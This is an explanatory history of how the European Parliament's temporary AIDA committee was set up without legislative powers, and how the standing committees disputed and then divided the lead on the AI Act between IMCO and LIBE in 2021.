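# The European Parliament's AIDA committee, the standing committees and the allocation of the AI Act

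## How AIDA was created in 2020 and what it was not allowed to do

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. It studied artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022, held hearings and wrote a report, but had no power over legislation. That power stayed with the standing committees, permanent bodies that examine and amend draft laws, each in a fixed policy field. Four had a serious claim to handle artificial intelligence: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and Legal Affairs (JURI). When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the committees argued for seven months over who should lead on it, and IMCO and LIBE ended up leading jointly. Brando Benifei, an Italian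 social democrat, acted for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who also chaired AIDA, acted for LIBE.

The Parliament is the directly elected half of the EU's legislature. Its members sit by political group rather than by country, and in 2020 the three largest groups were the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe. The Parliament's President and the group chairs form the Conference of Presidents, which settles disputes between committees. In June 2020 it proposed the mandate that barred AIDA from working on draft laws.

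### How a draft law passes through the Parliament

Most EU laws begin as a Commission proposal, and both the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member governments) have to agree on the text. The Parliament's President refers the proposal to a lead committee, which picks one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts a report, in practice a long list of amendments to the Commission's text, and the other political groups each name a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the proposal. Other committees may send opinions. The lead committee then votes on the report and sends it to the plenary, the sitting of all members, which can approve, amend or reject the draft law.

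The lead committee not only prepares a text for the plenary but also plays a central part in negotiations between its own vote and the final vote. Under the May 2023 version of the rules of procedure for the 2019 to 2024 term (European Parliament, 2023), a committee that has adopted its report may decide, by a majority of its members, to open negotiations with the Council based on it. The plenary votes on that decision only if enough members or groups request a vote by the end of the following day. The rapporteur leads the negotiating team, the committee's chair presides over it, and the shadow rapporteurs sit on it. The team meets the Council and the Commission in three-way talks ("trilogues"). If they reach a deal, the lead committee takes a single yes-or-no vote on it. The plenary then normally does the same, unless it decides to consider amendments instead.

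A member outside the lead committee can vote on the finished law but has little part in writing it, so committees compete to lead on legislative files.

### Sharing a file, and who decides

Annex VI to the rules sets out each committee's field. Many draft laws fall within several fields, and under the 2019 to 2024 rules committees could share them in three ways.

A plain opinion under Rule 56 was the weakest way for a committee to influence a file led by another. The interested committee sent its suggestions to the lead committee, which voted on them and could reject them.

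Under Rule 57, an associated committee had firmer rights. The arrangement was available when, for instance, different parts of a matter fell within the competence of different committees. The lead committee kept its formal status but took on duties to the associated committee, which are reproduced in *Terminology for Parliamentary Work* (2024), a glossary from TermCoord, the Parliament's terminology unit. It had to cooperate sincerely over the timetable and respect the associated committee's right to determine which amendments went to the plenary on matters within that committee's "exclusive competence". In an older version of the rule (European Parliament, 2013), the associated committee's power also depended on whether its competence was exclusive. If it was, the lead committee had to accept its amendments without a vote. On matters that both committees covered, the lead committee could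 reject the amendments, and the associated committee could then table them directly in plenary.

JURI's report on the ethics of AI shows how many committees could be involved in one text. Eight worked on it, although it was not a draft law. The title page of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) names JURI as the lead and IMCO, LIBE, Foreign Affairs and Transport as associated committees, each with its own rapporteur. Employment, Environment and Culture gave ordinary opinions.

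Under the joint committee procedure (Rule 58), the rapporteurs of the committees involved write a single draft report. The committees examine it and vote on it together, with their chairs presiding jointly. The committees can use the rights of a lead committee only when they act together, so no committee can open negotiations with the Council by itself. If they disagree about how to run those negotiations, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs decides the arrangements.

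Committees could not adopt the joint procedure just by agreeing among themselves. When they disputed a file, the question went to the Conference of Presidents, which could order the joint procedure if the matter fell "indissociably" within the fields of several committees and the question was of major importance. Both conditions leave a lot to judgement, and those judging were mostly the leaders of the political groups, who each had members on every committee concerned and an interest in who became rapporteur. A competence dispute therefore ends as a negotiation between the groups, although it looks like a legal question about Annex VI.

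Under a reform in force since 16 July 2024, the President can refer a proposal to up to three committees, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), the Parliament's in-house research body. In the Parliament's current rulebook, Rule 59 covers the joint procedure and Rule 57 covers ordinary opinions. The chapter on committee procedure has no separate rule for associated committees.

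### What the standing committees already held

By the time the Parliament created AIDA, the standing committees had already divided much of the subject among themselves. About a dozen substantive reports on AI were in preparation in May 2020, according to *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, which added that dividing the work between committees "has not been easy".

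JURI held the most ground. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, a note from a European criminal law journal, lists its reports and their authors:

- Ethics: Ibán García del Blanco (S&D, Spain) proposed the text of an EU regulation, along with a new European agency for AI.
- Civil liability: Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) wanted strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for those who deploy high-risk systems.
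- Intellectual property: Stéphane Séjourné (Renew Europe, France) covered rights in the development of AI. The Parliament's eventual position was that only humans can own such rights, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *What is the European Parliament's position on artificial intelligence* (2020) records.

LIBE had a report on AI in criminal law and its use by police and courts, in which Tudor Ciuhodaru (S&D, Romania) called for a moratorium on facial recognition systems for law enforcement. IMCO had acted first, with a resolution on automated decision-making that asked, among other things, for extra powers over the transparency of algorithms to be considered for market surveillance authorities. Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that the plenary adopted the resolution by a show of hands on 12 February 2020. ITRE had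 yet to report on "excellence and trust", the theme of the Commission's white paper on AI, and IMCO had another report to come, on safety and liability.

None of these texts had legal force, because they were own-initiative reports, which lead at most to a resolution of the Parliament. JURI's ethics report still came close to lawmaking. It relied on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament ask the Commission to propose a law, and the committee annexed the wording it wanted for that law.

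There was a decent case for coordinating the committees' work. When JURI discussed its draft ethics and liability reports on 12 May 2020, many members complained that the two defined terms differently, including what counted as a high-risk system. If JURI could not make its own two reports consistent, then JURI, LIBE, IMCO and ITRE were unlikely to arrive separately at one position. But a coordinator would need some power over the standing committees, and they had good reason to refuse that.

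### The bargaining of January to June 2020

The idea of new special committees came from Klaus Welle, the Parliament's Secretary-General, and Antonio Tajani, its former President, who had earlier suggested a working group on digital issues. Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees* (18 February 2020) reports that Manfred Weber, who chaired the EPP group, adapted the idea to his own priorities and pressed for a committee on cancer. The leaders of the three largest groups settled on three committees and gave each group first claim on one: the EPP on cancer, S&D on disinformation, and Renew Europe on artificial intelligence and "digital business". They shared out the posts well before they agreed on what the AI committee would do.

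The negotiators seem to have agreed throughout that the committee would have no legislative power. *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee*, by Petitjean and Hansens, describes a draft mandate that was circulating by early February. The committee would have 30 to 35 members, sit for twelve months and, at most, adopt a non-legislative own-initiative report. It was not to encroach on the standing committees already active on AI, such as Legal Affairs, Industry and Consumer Protection. Its main job would be to examine, in a coordinated way, the package of digital policy papers that the Commission was due to publish on 19 February.

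Even so, the Greens/EFA group in particular feared that the new bodies would reduce the powers of the standing committees, and Agence Europe found members in each of the three big groups who agreed. Their concern was understandable, because the group leaders had struck the bargain and their groups would get the chairs, while any loss would fall on members who had spent years building up a position in IMCO or JURI. A special committee without a vote on legislation can still draw attention, staff and expert witnesses away from the standing committees, and it can settle the political line on a subject before the draft law arrives.

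Disagreement over the scope of the mandate delayed the committee's creation. In March, Petitjean and Fontana reported in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* that talks had stuck on the committee's title. S&D wanted it to deal only with artificial intelligence, while Renew Europe, which was due to get the chair, wanted it to cover digital affairs as well. The two journalists linked the dispute to work under way on digital policy, above all on the future Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), where the political groups already held a large number of own-initiative reports. A committee covering all digital affairs would have overlapped with all of those reports. The EPP thought the scope too narrow and wanted fewer seats on each committee, while S&D wanted more.

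By mid-May, with the pandemic disrupting schedules, the negotiations had nearly stalled. The Conference of Presidents reached a deal on 11 June. Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* noted that the AI committee would not cover digital business, although Renew Europe had hoped it would. S&D had therefore won on scope, but not completely. Two of the four Commission papers that AIDA received as its starting point were a data strategy and a general digital strategy, and its name included "in a Digital Age".

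Because of the delay, AIDA did not yet legally exist when the Commission's public consultation on its AI white paper was due to close on 14 June, three days after the deal. The white paper was one of the documents the new committee was supposed to examine.

### The decision of 18 June 2020

The plenary approved AIDA on 18 June by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. In the same sitting, it approved the cancer committee by 651 to 28, with 8 abstentions, and a committee on foreign interference and disinformation by 548 to 83, with 56 abstentions. About one in ten voting members abstained on AIDA, but it is unclear how many did so to protect a standing committee.

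The European Parliament's press release *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee* also gives the general rule that bodies of this kind "cannot adopt legislative texts". In practice, the President could not refer a draft law to AIDA, and AIDA could not appoint a rapporteur for one, share the lead on one under Rule 58, or send anyone to a trilogue.

The remaining limits are in the decision itself, which has the reference P9_TA(2020)0162. The Polish text in the EU's Official Journal, the European Parliament's *Powołanie komisji specjalnej ds. cyfryzacji i sztucznej inteligencji* (2020), gives AIDA 33 members, a term of twelve months from its first meeting, and "strictly defined" responsibilities. There were four of these:

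- to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, across thirteen fields that run from skills and employment to defence and e-government;
- to investigate the challenge of deploying AI and its contribution to business value and growth;
- to analyse the approach of countries outside the EU;
- to submit to the responsible standing committees an evaluation that defines common EU objectives for the medium and long term, with the main steps needed to reach them.

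This list is narrower than the committee's name suggests. The thirteen fields do not include policing, which was LIBE's concern. Fundamental rights come up only in the recitals, which explain why the Parliament acted. Legislation does not appear in any of the four tasks, whereas the foreign interference committee was expressly required to identify areas that might need legislative measures.

The last task was unusual because a committee of the Parliament normally works towards a plenary vote, whereas AIDA had to submit its evaluation to other committees. Under the second paragraph of the decision, all of AIDA's recommendations also had to go to the competent standing committees, which would take further action if necessary. The decision let those committees judge what was necessary, and it set them no deadline and did not require them to reply. Under the third paragraph, the powers, staff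 and resources of the standing committees that dealt with EU legislation in AIDA's field remained unchanged, and AIDA was not allowed to duplicate them. AIDA could bring only reports to the plenary. The ninth paragraph allowed an interim report and required a final one, with factual findings and recommendations, "without prejudice" to the standing committees' competences under Annex VI.

These clauses appear to be routine wording rather than concessions won by the Greens and their allies, since the texts for the other two committees contain similar ones. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a decision on setting up a special committee* (2020), for the cancer committee, has the same clause on powers, staff and resources and nearly the same one on recommendations. The foreign interference committee's mandate, the European Parliament's *Constitution d'une commission spéciale sur l'ingérence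 étrangère dans l'ensemble des processus démocratiques* (2020), also protects powers and resources and has the same paragraph on the final report. In a passage on confidential evidence, all three texts cite the same EU regulation on pesticides, which has nothing to do with artificial intelligence or election meddling. The drafters were most likely reusing an older mandate, as the Parliament had run a special committee on pesticides in 2018.

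AIDA's mandate differs from the others in two ways that leave the committee slightly worse off. It contains the words "strictly defined", which neither of the other texts has. And in the French text of the foreign interference mandate, the standing committees must take that committee's recommendation into account in their work, while AIDA's recommendations only had to reach them. Translation may account for part of the second difference. The first is harder to explain that way, and it is consistent with the political groups' months of dispute over AIDA's scope.

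The Parliament wanted a "holistic approach providing a common, long-term position" from AIDA, according to the recitals quoted in English in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work*. But it gave AIDA no way to hold other committees to such a position, and it did not ask them to wait. AIDA first met on 23 September 2020 and elected Tudorache, of Renew Europe, as its chair. JURI's ethics report, with its annexed text for a regulation, came out fifteen days later.

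## What AIDA did beside the standing committees, September 2020 to May 2022

AIDA's members chose Tudorache as chair by acclamation. The four vice-chairs were Miapetra Kumpula-Natri (S&D, Finland), Geoffroy Didier (EPP, France), Edina Tóth (EPP, Hungary) and Birgit Sippel (S&D, Germany). AIDA had no draft laws to amend, so Tudorache proposed two other tasks, neither of which overlapped with what the standing committees were drafting. In the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, he said AIDA would "look beyond regulation" and prepare a medium- and long-term plan for AI in Europe. It would also study "AI diplomacy", meaning how the EU could promote its approach abroad alongside countries with similar values.

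### A joint hearing and what came of it

Much of AIDA's work consisted of public hearings, some organised with a standing committee, and working papers that summarised them. On 14 June 2021 it held a hearing with the Committee on Agriculture and Rural Development (AGRI). The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* (2021) describes two panels of four speakers each, the first on how AI could make farming smarter and more sustainable, and the second on agricultural development and food security.

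The speakers disagreed on fairly basic points. Francesca Hennig-Possenti, a lawyer at the machinery maker John Deere, argued that farming would need AI to feed up to nine billion people by 2050. Rian Wanstreet, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, thought AI was the wrong technology to rely on, citing ransomware attacks on the food supply, AI's energy use, and field conditions too messy to produce clean training data. Mute Schimpf, a food campaigner, asked who could collect farmers' data and pass it on, and noted that better crop rotation can also reduce pesticide use.

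The working paper summarises each speaker and prints statements by six political groups, with a disclaimer that these do not necessarily represent the Parliament's position. The EPP expected AI to help farmers produce more at lower cost, while the Greens warned that adding it to the current farming model would make farmers more dependent on large companies. AIDA did not try to settle such questions, and the paper contains no joint recommendation from the two committees. Pierluigi Londero, a Commission official on the first panel, had connected the subject to two draft laws, the AI Act and the Data Governance Act, but AIDA could not amend either.

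Such a hearing gave both committees the same expert evidence without requiring either to give up any authority, which is probably why it was easy to arrange. It had little visible effect on AIDA's conclusions. AIDA's final report was built around six case studies: health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market, and democracy. The report cites a working paper on each of these subjects, but not the working paper on agriculture.

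### Members who sat on both sides

AIDA's more important connection to the standing committees was through its members. García del Blanco, Voss and Séjourné, who had written JURI's three reports on AI, all belonged to AIDA, and Voss became its rapporteur. Sippel had worked on digital policy in LIBE before AIDA existed and was among the members who tabled the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2020) to LIBE's report on the Digital Services Act and fundamental rights.

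Didier's case shows that the standing committees had more power over legislation than AIDA. While a vice-chair of AIDA, Didier wrote JURI's opinion on the draft Digital Services Act, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2021). JURI was an associated committee on that file, so Didier could propose changes to a future law there, but only to a resolution in AIDA. Kumpula-Natri was later a shadow rapporteur for ITRE's opinion on the AI Act, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page from a database of members' work. Eva Maydell, the EPP Group's coordinator in AIDA, wrote that opinion.

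Members could therefore use what they learned in AIDA in the committees that made law, and they also brought those committees' positions to AIDA. In December 2021, for example, García del Blanco tabled two amendments to have AIDA endorse a European agency for AI, as JURI's ethics report had done.

AIDA's twelve-month term was due to end in September 2021. When the European Parliament set AIDA up, it explained that a special committee can sit longer only if the Parliament extends its term when it expires. The Parliament extended AIDA's term by about six months, to 23 March 2022, so Voss drafted the committee's final report while the standing committees were still arguing over who should lead on the AI Act.

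### Voss's draft and the call for a digital committee

In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), dated 2 November, Voss described technological competition as "a fight for survival for the EU" and warned that Europe could become "a digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. When he presented the text to AIDA on 9 November, he told members that European companies risked being "sidelined" without action, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*.

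Voss had to leave out many of his policy recommendations because of the Parliament's length limit for such reports. He put a complete version on his website, with the omitted paragraphs highlighted, and said he would table them again as amendments.

After listing what the EU lacked, from legal certainty to funding, Voss wrote in paragraph 158 that the Parliament needed "an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers" to respond to challenges that cut across policy fields. He added that until it had one, the Parliament should define "clear competences among existing committees" so that they could follow up on every part of AIDA's "Roadmap", its list of policy recommendations.

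Voss was asking for a temporary committee that could handle draft laws, which went well beyond extending AIDA's mandate. The Parliament had no such committee at the time, though a later amendment to its rules provided for "temporary legislative committees". The paragraph does not mention the dispute over the AI Act, but members who read it in November 2021 would almost certainly have seen the connection, because the standing committees had spent more than six months failing to agree on the same question that Voss wanted settled in advance.

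In paragraphs 159 to 164, Voss divided the follow-up among fourteen standing committees and one subcommittee. The last column gives the paragraph of the final report that covers the same subject.

| Draft paragraph | Subject | Committees named in the draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | Digital law-making, governance, ethical standards, access to data | JURI, IMCO, ITRE, LIBE, Constitutional Affairs | 298 |
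| 160 | Digital single market, abuse of market power | Economic and Monetary Affairs, IMCO, JURI | 299 |
| 161 | Infrastructure, connectivity, the Green Deal | Environment, Agriculture, Regional Development, Transport, ITRE, Economic and Monetary Affairs, IMCO | 300 |
| 162 | Digital skills, education, keeping talent in Europe | Culture, Employment, ITRE | 301 |
| 163 | AI in public administration and health care | Environment, ITRE, JURI, LIBE | 302 |
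| 164 | Military and security questions | Foreign Affairs, International Trade, LIBE, the Subcommittee on Security and Defence | 303 |

ITRE appears four times, and IMCO, JURI and LIBE three times each. The list gives a reasonable idea of which committees should handle skills or defence. It is least helpful on the regulation of AI, the one contested subject and the one on which the Parliament most needed an answer. Although Voss had called for clear competences, paragraph 159 assigns that subject to all four committees with a serious claim to it, adds Constitutional Affairs, and does not rank them. He may have had little choice, since any ranking would have taken a side in the dispute over the AI Act, and AIDA's mandate left the standing committees' powers unchanged.

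### How the proposal disappeared

Members tabled more than 1,370 amendments to the draft. Those to the closing paragraphs, in the Swedish edition from the European Parliament, show six different responses to paragraph 158:

- Tudorache and Svenja Hahn (Renew Europe, Germany) wanted more than Voss did. They replaced the ad hoc committee with a fully fledged digital committee with legislative powers.
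- Andrus Ansip (Renew Europe, Estonia) and three others deleted the new committee but kept the demand for clear competences.
- The Greens did much the same, and tied the competences to upcoming legislation on digital policy and AI.
- Brando Benifei and eight other S&D members deleted both ideas.
- The Left group also deleted both.
- Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member of the conservative ECR group, proposed that a future review of the Parliament's working methods should weigh alternatives to the traditional committee model. Until then, committees should respect clear competences and avoid needless quarrels that delay the Parliament's work and put political profile ahead of expertise.

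Bourgeois's text comes closest to commenting directly on the dispute over the AI Act. Tudorache's amendment revived the wider digital remit that Renew Europe had sought for AIDA in 2020, as Petitjean and Fontana reported at the time. By late 2021, however, Renew Europe was divided. Ansip, who negotiated the report for the group as shadow rapporteur, opposed a new committee, while Hahn, the group's coordinator in AIDA, and Tudorache, AIDA's chair, supported one. The ALDE Party (2022), a European liberal party, identifies Ansip and Hahn in these roles. S&D, the Greens and The Left also opposed the proposal, so it had little chance. The idea came back when the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) asked for a standing committee on AI and robotics.

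Opposition to the lists of named committees was less organised. S&D, The Left and Bourgeois proposed removing the names from paragraph 159, and the Greens proposed deleting the whole paragraph. Voss and other EPP members instead tried to add ITRE to paragraph 160. The amendments include no reasons, and some signatories do not seem to have cared very much. Nine S&D members asked to remove the committees from paragraph 162, on skills, but six of them also signed an amendment to the same paragraph that kept the committees.

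None of the institutional proposals in paragraph 158 survived. Paragraph 297, the corresponding paragraph of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), leaves the follow-up to the Commission, the member states and the Parliament, and describes the Parliament's committees only as "relevant". The next six paragraphs keep the subjects of Voss's list but name no committee. The closing instruction sends the resolution to the Council and the Commission. It does not mention the standing committees, although AIDA's mandate required that they receive its recommendations.

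These changes most likely came from negotiation between the groups rather than from separate votes on each amendment. According to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), the minutes of AIDA's last meeting, the committee adopted every compromise amendment, and the individual amendments they covered then lapsed. The committee approved the report that afternoon by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The EPP, S&D, Renew Europe and Green members all voted in favour, along with two non-attached members. The two votes against came from The Left, and the abstentions from ECR and the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The plenary approved the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), an official summary of the resolution.

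### What the report meant for the AI Act

AIDA could not amend the AI Act, but it could adopt a resolution on the same questions before the lead committees had voted. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, reported for the news outlet EURACTIV that Voss had been accused within the Parliament of trying to link AIDA's report to the AI Act. Several parliamentary officials told him that the connection should not be exaggerated. They saw the report as a political message and expected much tougher negotiations over the regulation.

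The accusation had some basis. In the draft, Voss argued that very few AI uses were risky and that only those required regulatory action. He wanted police forces to use "real-time facial recognition in select locations", and he wanted military AI exempt from civilian AI legislation. He preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI" as the supervisor of the future law. Legislators would have to decide all of these questions in the AI Act.

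If Voss was linking the two files, so was most of the committee. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) show members from almost every group arguing over the supervisory body as if they were already negotiating the regulation. Besides García del Blanco's proposal for an agency, Ansip and other liberals asked to include private-sector representatives on the board, and Voss wanted business, research and civil society to attend without a vote. Tudorache and Benifei, who went on to lead on the AI Act, each tabled an amendment that dropped the stated preference for a board over an agency. That kept the question open, which would have suited anyone who still had to negotiate it.

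Law enforcement was the hardest part of AIDA's report. Mangin reports in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated* that when AIDA debated the text on 10 February 2022, less than six weeks before its final vote, members had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second. Voss complained that the same disagreements kept returning, including over data protection and whether to mention China by name. Benifei welcomed the improvements to the opening section but said much work remained on his group's main concerns. Ansip wanted the report to leave out law enforcement because the Parliament would have to debate it later.

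Ansip got part of what he wanted. In Bertuzzi's account, the final text left out facial recognition, but Voss managed to include language on AI for law enforcement. Voss also secured passages on the risk-based approach, under which more dangerous uses face stricter rules, and on regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. Left-leaning and centrist members made him drop his calls to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the warning about a digital colony was also cut.

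How much Voss gained from this is debatable. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act already contained the risk-based approach and the sandboxes, so on those points the report mostly endorsed the draft law. Sandboxes also caused little controversy within AIDA, where the Greens and the EPP had tabled almost identical paragraphs supporting them. The language on law enforcement was a more substantial success, since Ansip had wanted none, but it left out facial recognition, the question that divided members most.

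Voss did not address the accusation in his published comments at the time. He presented the report as a chance to promote a "human-centric and trustworthy approach to AI", and in the plenary debate he returned to language that negotiators had removed from the text. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) reported that he told members Europe would be resigned to the status of "digital colonies" if it lost its leading position. Tudorache, by then LIBE's co-rapporteur for the AI Act, connected the report with legislation in general terms, telling Bertuzzi's readers that Europe's future competitiveness depended on "the rules we set in place today". Ansip, whose description was closer to that of the officials, called the report "a good vision paper" in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring, a site that follows the EU institutions.

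## How IMCO and LIBE came to share the AI Act, April 2021 to January 2022

AIDA was seven months into its work when the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal rested on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely within the single market, was the basis for nearly all of the text. The Commission needed Article 16, which concerns the protection of personal data, only to restrict police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. IMCO dealt with the single market, and LIBE with data protection and policing, so the legal bases alone gave both committees a claim to the proposal.

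### Why five committees could claim the proposal

Most of the draft worked like product safety law. The European Parliament's *AI act* reproduces the Commission's wording of recital 1, which gave the purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market", with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A company would have to meet a set of requirements before selling a "high-risk" system. In recital 28, which the European Parliament (2023) later printed beside its own amendments, the Commission gave factory robots, care robots and medical diagnostic systems as examples.

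The Commission also classed much police software as high-risk, including lie detectors, tools that predict whether someone will offend, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. In recital 38 it noted the "significant degree of power imbalance" when law enforcement uses AI. Real-time biometric identification had stricter rules. Under recital 21, each use by the police in a public place needed specific authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows how a committee member could try to change this text. Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, tabled an amendment to remove the word "each".

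This mixture made the file hard to divide. The makers of a surgical robot and of a police lie detector would have to meet the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, so a committee that weakened the requirements for one would weaken them for both. IMCO could reasonably argue that this was product law, which it handled regularly. LIBE could reply that a suspect's protection from a faulty machine would depend on that law.

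The other three committees had narrower claims. The Commission's draft dealt with many of the same subjects as JURI's ethics report, including transparency, human oversight and codes of conduct. ITRE could cite the technical requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity and the measures for start-ups. Culture and Education (CULT) had an interest in the list of high-risk uses, which included software that schools and universities use to admit or assess students.

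AIDA had studied AI more broadly than any of these standing committees, but it had no legislative power and so could not claim any part of the proposal. It could still discuss it. IEU Monitoring describes a joint debate with IMCO, which did have legislative power, in which members of both committees told Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, that the new rules had to guarantee transparency, safety and human oversight.

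### The challenge to IMCO and the October recommendation

The Parliament referred the proposal to IMCO alone on 8 June 2021, and IMCO gave the report to Benifei. Four committees objected. LIBE asked for the joint committee procedure, JURI and ITRE each challenged IMCO's lead, and CULT asked to become an associated committee.

The best record of what followed is a running table of "conflicts with other committees" that IMCO's staff kept for the coordinators, who each speak for a political group in the committee. One version appears in the European Parliament's *Protokols* (2021), the Latvian edition of IMCO's minutes for 11 October. It records that IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini of the German Greens, answered all four claims in a letter to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, asking to keep the lead and offering the other committees ordinary opinions or association. The chairs met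 online on 29 September and reached no agreement.

The table records what each committee wanted but not its reasons, and it presents the dispute from IMCO's side. Other entries give some idea of how committees argued. When the Employment committee claimed part of a law on machinery, IMCO answered that the proposal contained no provisions on occupational health and safety. IMCO could not use that defence against LIBE, because the AI Act plainly contained provisions on policing. LIBE claimed exclusive competence over two articles of a later law on political advertising because they involved the processing of personal data. It very likely made a similar argument about biometrics in the AI Act, but this is an inference.

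On 8 October, the Conference of Committee Chairs, led by Antonio Tajani of the EPP, recommended that IMCO share the lead with JURI. ITRE would be an associated committee with exclusive competence over some provisions and shared competence over others, while LIBE and CULT would have only shared competence.

*AI regulation* (2021), published by the German news service Table.Media on 14 October, reported that this supposed solution seemed to have rekindled the conflict. The recommendation gave neither committee what it wanted. IMCO had offered association at most and now had to share the lead. LIBE had asked for a joint lead and would get weaker rights than ITRE, even though one of the two legal bases concerned its own field. With only shared competence, LIBE could not be sure of controlling even the rules on facial recognition in public places. The recommendation had some logic, since the biometric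 provisions took up little of the text and a committee could have handled them as an associate, but they were also the part most likely to cause a public argument.

The question now went to the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders had other committee disputes to settle. On 14 October they postponed a decision on how to divide the "Fit for 55" climate laws among committees. Agence Europe's *‘Fit for 55’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents postpones decision* (2021) gives two explanations from unnamed sources: lack of time, and opposition from the EPP and Renew Europe to S&D's alternative proposal. The leaders may have traded concessions on one file for concessions on another, but there is no direct evidence that the AI Act was part of such a deal.

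By 8 November IMCO expected a decision on the 18th, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the Danish edition of that day's minutes. The rival committees could still work together when no legislative power was at stake. That afternoon IMCO held a hearing with ITRE, JURI, LIBE and the special committees on AI and foreign interference, at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave evidence. Tudorache spoke as AIDA's chair.

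No decision came on the 18th. On 25 November the group leaders settled two of IMCO's other disputes, over machinery and consumer credit, following the committee chairs' recommendation both times, but left the AI Act undecided. The next day a commentator in Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021) wrote that committees and rapporteurs compete hardest for the most prominent laws, because a report brings "profile, power", and that the people with the necessary expertise often do not come first. On the morning of 1 December, the state of play in another Danish edition of IMCO's minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), still listed JURI as the proposed joint lead.

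### The decision of 1 December 2021

That evening the Conference of Presidents gave the joint lead to IMCO and LIBE. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), published the following day, put the length of the dispute at seven months, counting from the Commission's proposal. The exact terms are in the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of IMCO's minutes for 25 January 2022:

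| Committee | Its request | Recommendation, 8 October | Decision, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competence | Joint lead with IMCO |
| JURI | Lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated, exclusive and shared competence, with extra cooperation |
| ITRE | Lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence | As recommended |
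| CULT | Associated | Associated, shared competence | As recommended |

The group leaders therefore changed only IMCO's partner, replacing JURI with LIBE. JURI received the "extra cooperation" as consolation, which the minutes record as "Rule 57+" without defining it. In a separate case over an industrial strategy report, the equivalent plus sign on an ordinary opinion allowed the other committees' rapporteurs to attend the shadow rapporteurs' meetings. JURI probably got something comparable.

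The leaders' reasons for the change are the least documented part of the story. The minutes give no reasons and record no vote. Article 16 and the provisions on policing made a good legal case for LIBE. Party interests were also at stake. Voss was an obvious candidate to lead for JURI, and his appointment would have put the EPP in charge of the file alongside S&D. With LIBE as the partner, the lead rapporteurs came from S&D and Renew Europe. The two committee chairs, who would preside over the negotiating team, were Cavazzini of the Greens and Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish social democrat. The EPP, the Parliament's largest group, held none of those four posts. Someone in the room very probably noticed this, but that does not prove that the leaders decided for that reason.

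Voss was "somewhat unhappy" because he would have preferred JURI to lead, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from eco, the German internet industry association. He could still take part in the joint committee's debates because he was also a substitute member of LIBE.

While the Parliament was still deciding who would work on the AI Act, the member governments were already rewriting it. The same newsletter describes a Council compromise text of 29 November on the first seven articles. Slovenia, which chaired the Council, wanted to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies, leave national security outside the law, and give the police more exemptions for biometric recognition. In October 2022, Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) used the Parliament's dispute over the AI Act as its opening example.

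### Which articles went to which committee

*Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the committees' responsibilities using the article numbers of the final Act. Three of the articles had different numbers in the 2021 proposal. The table gives both numbers and names the member each committee chose to write its opinion.

| Committee | Rapporteur | Subject | Article in the proposal | Article in the final Act |
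|---|---|---|---|---|
| JURI | Axel Voss (EPP) | Information for those who deploy high-risk systems | 13 | 13 |
| | | Human oversight | 14 | 14 |
| | | Transparency rules for certain systems | 52 | 50 |
| | | Codes of conduct | 69 | 95 |
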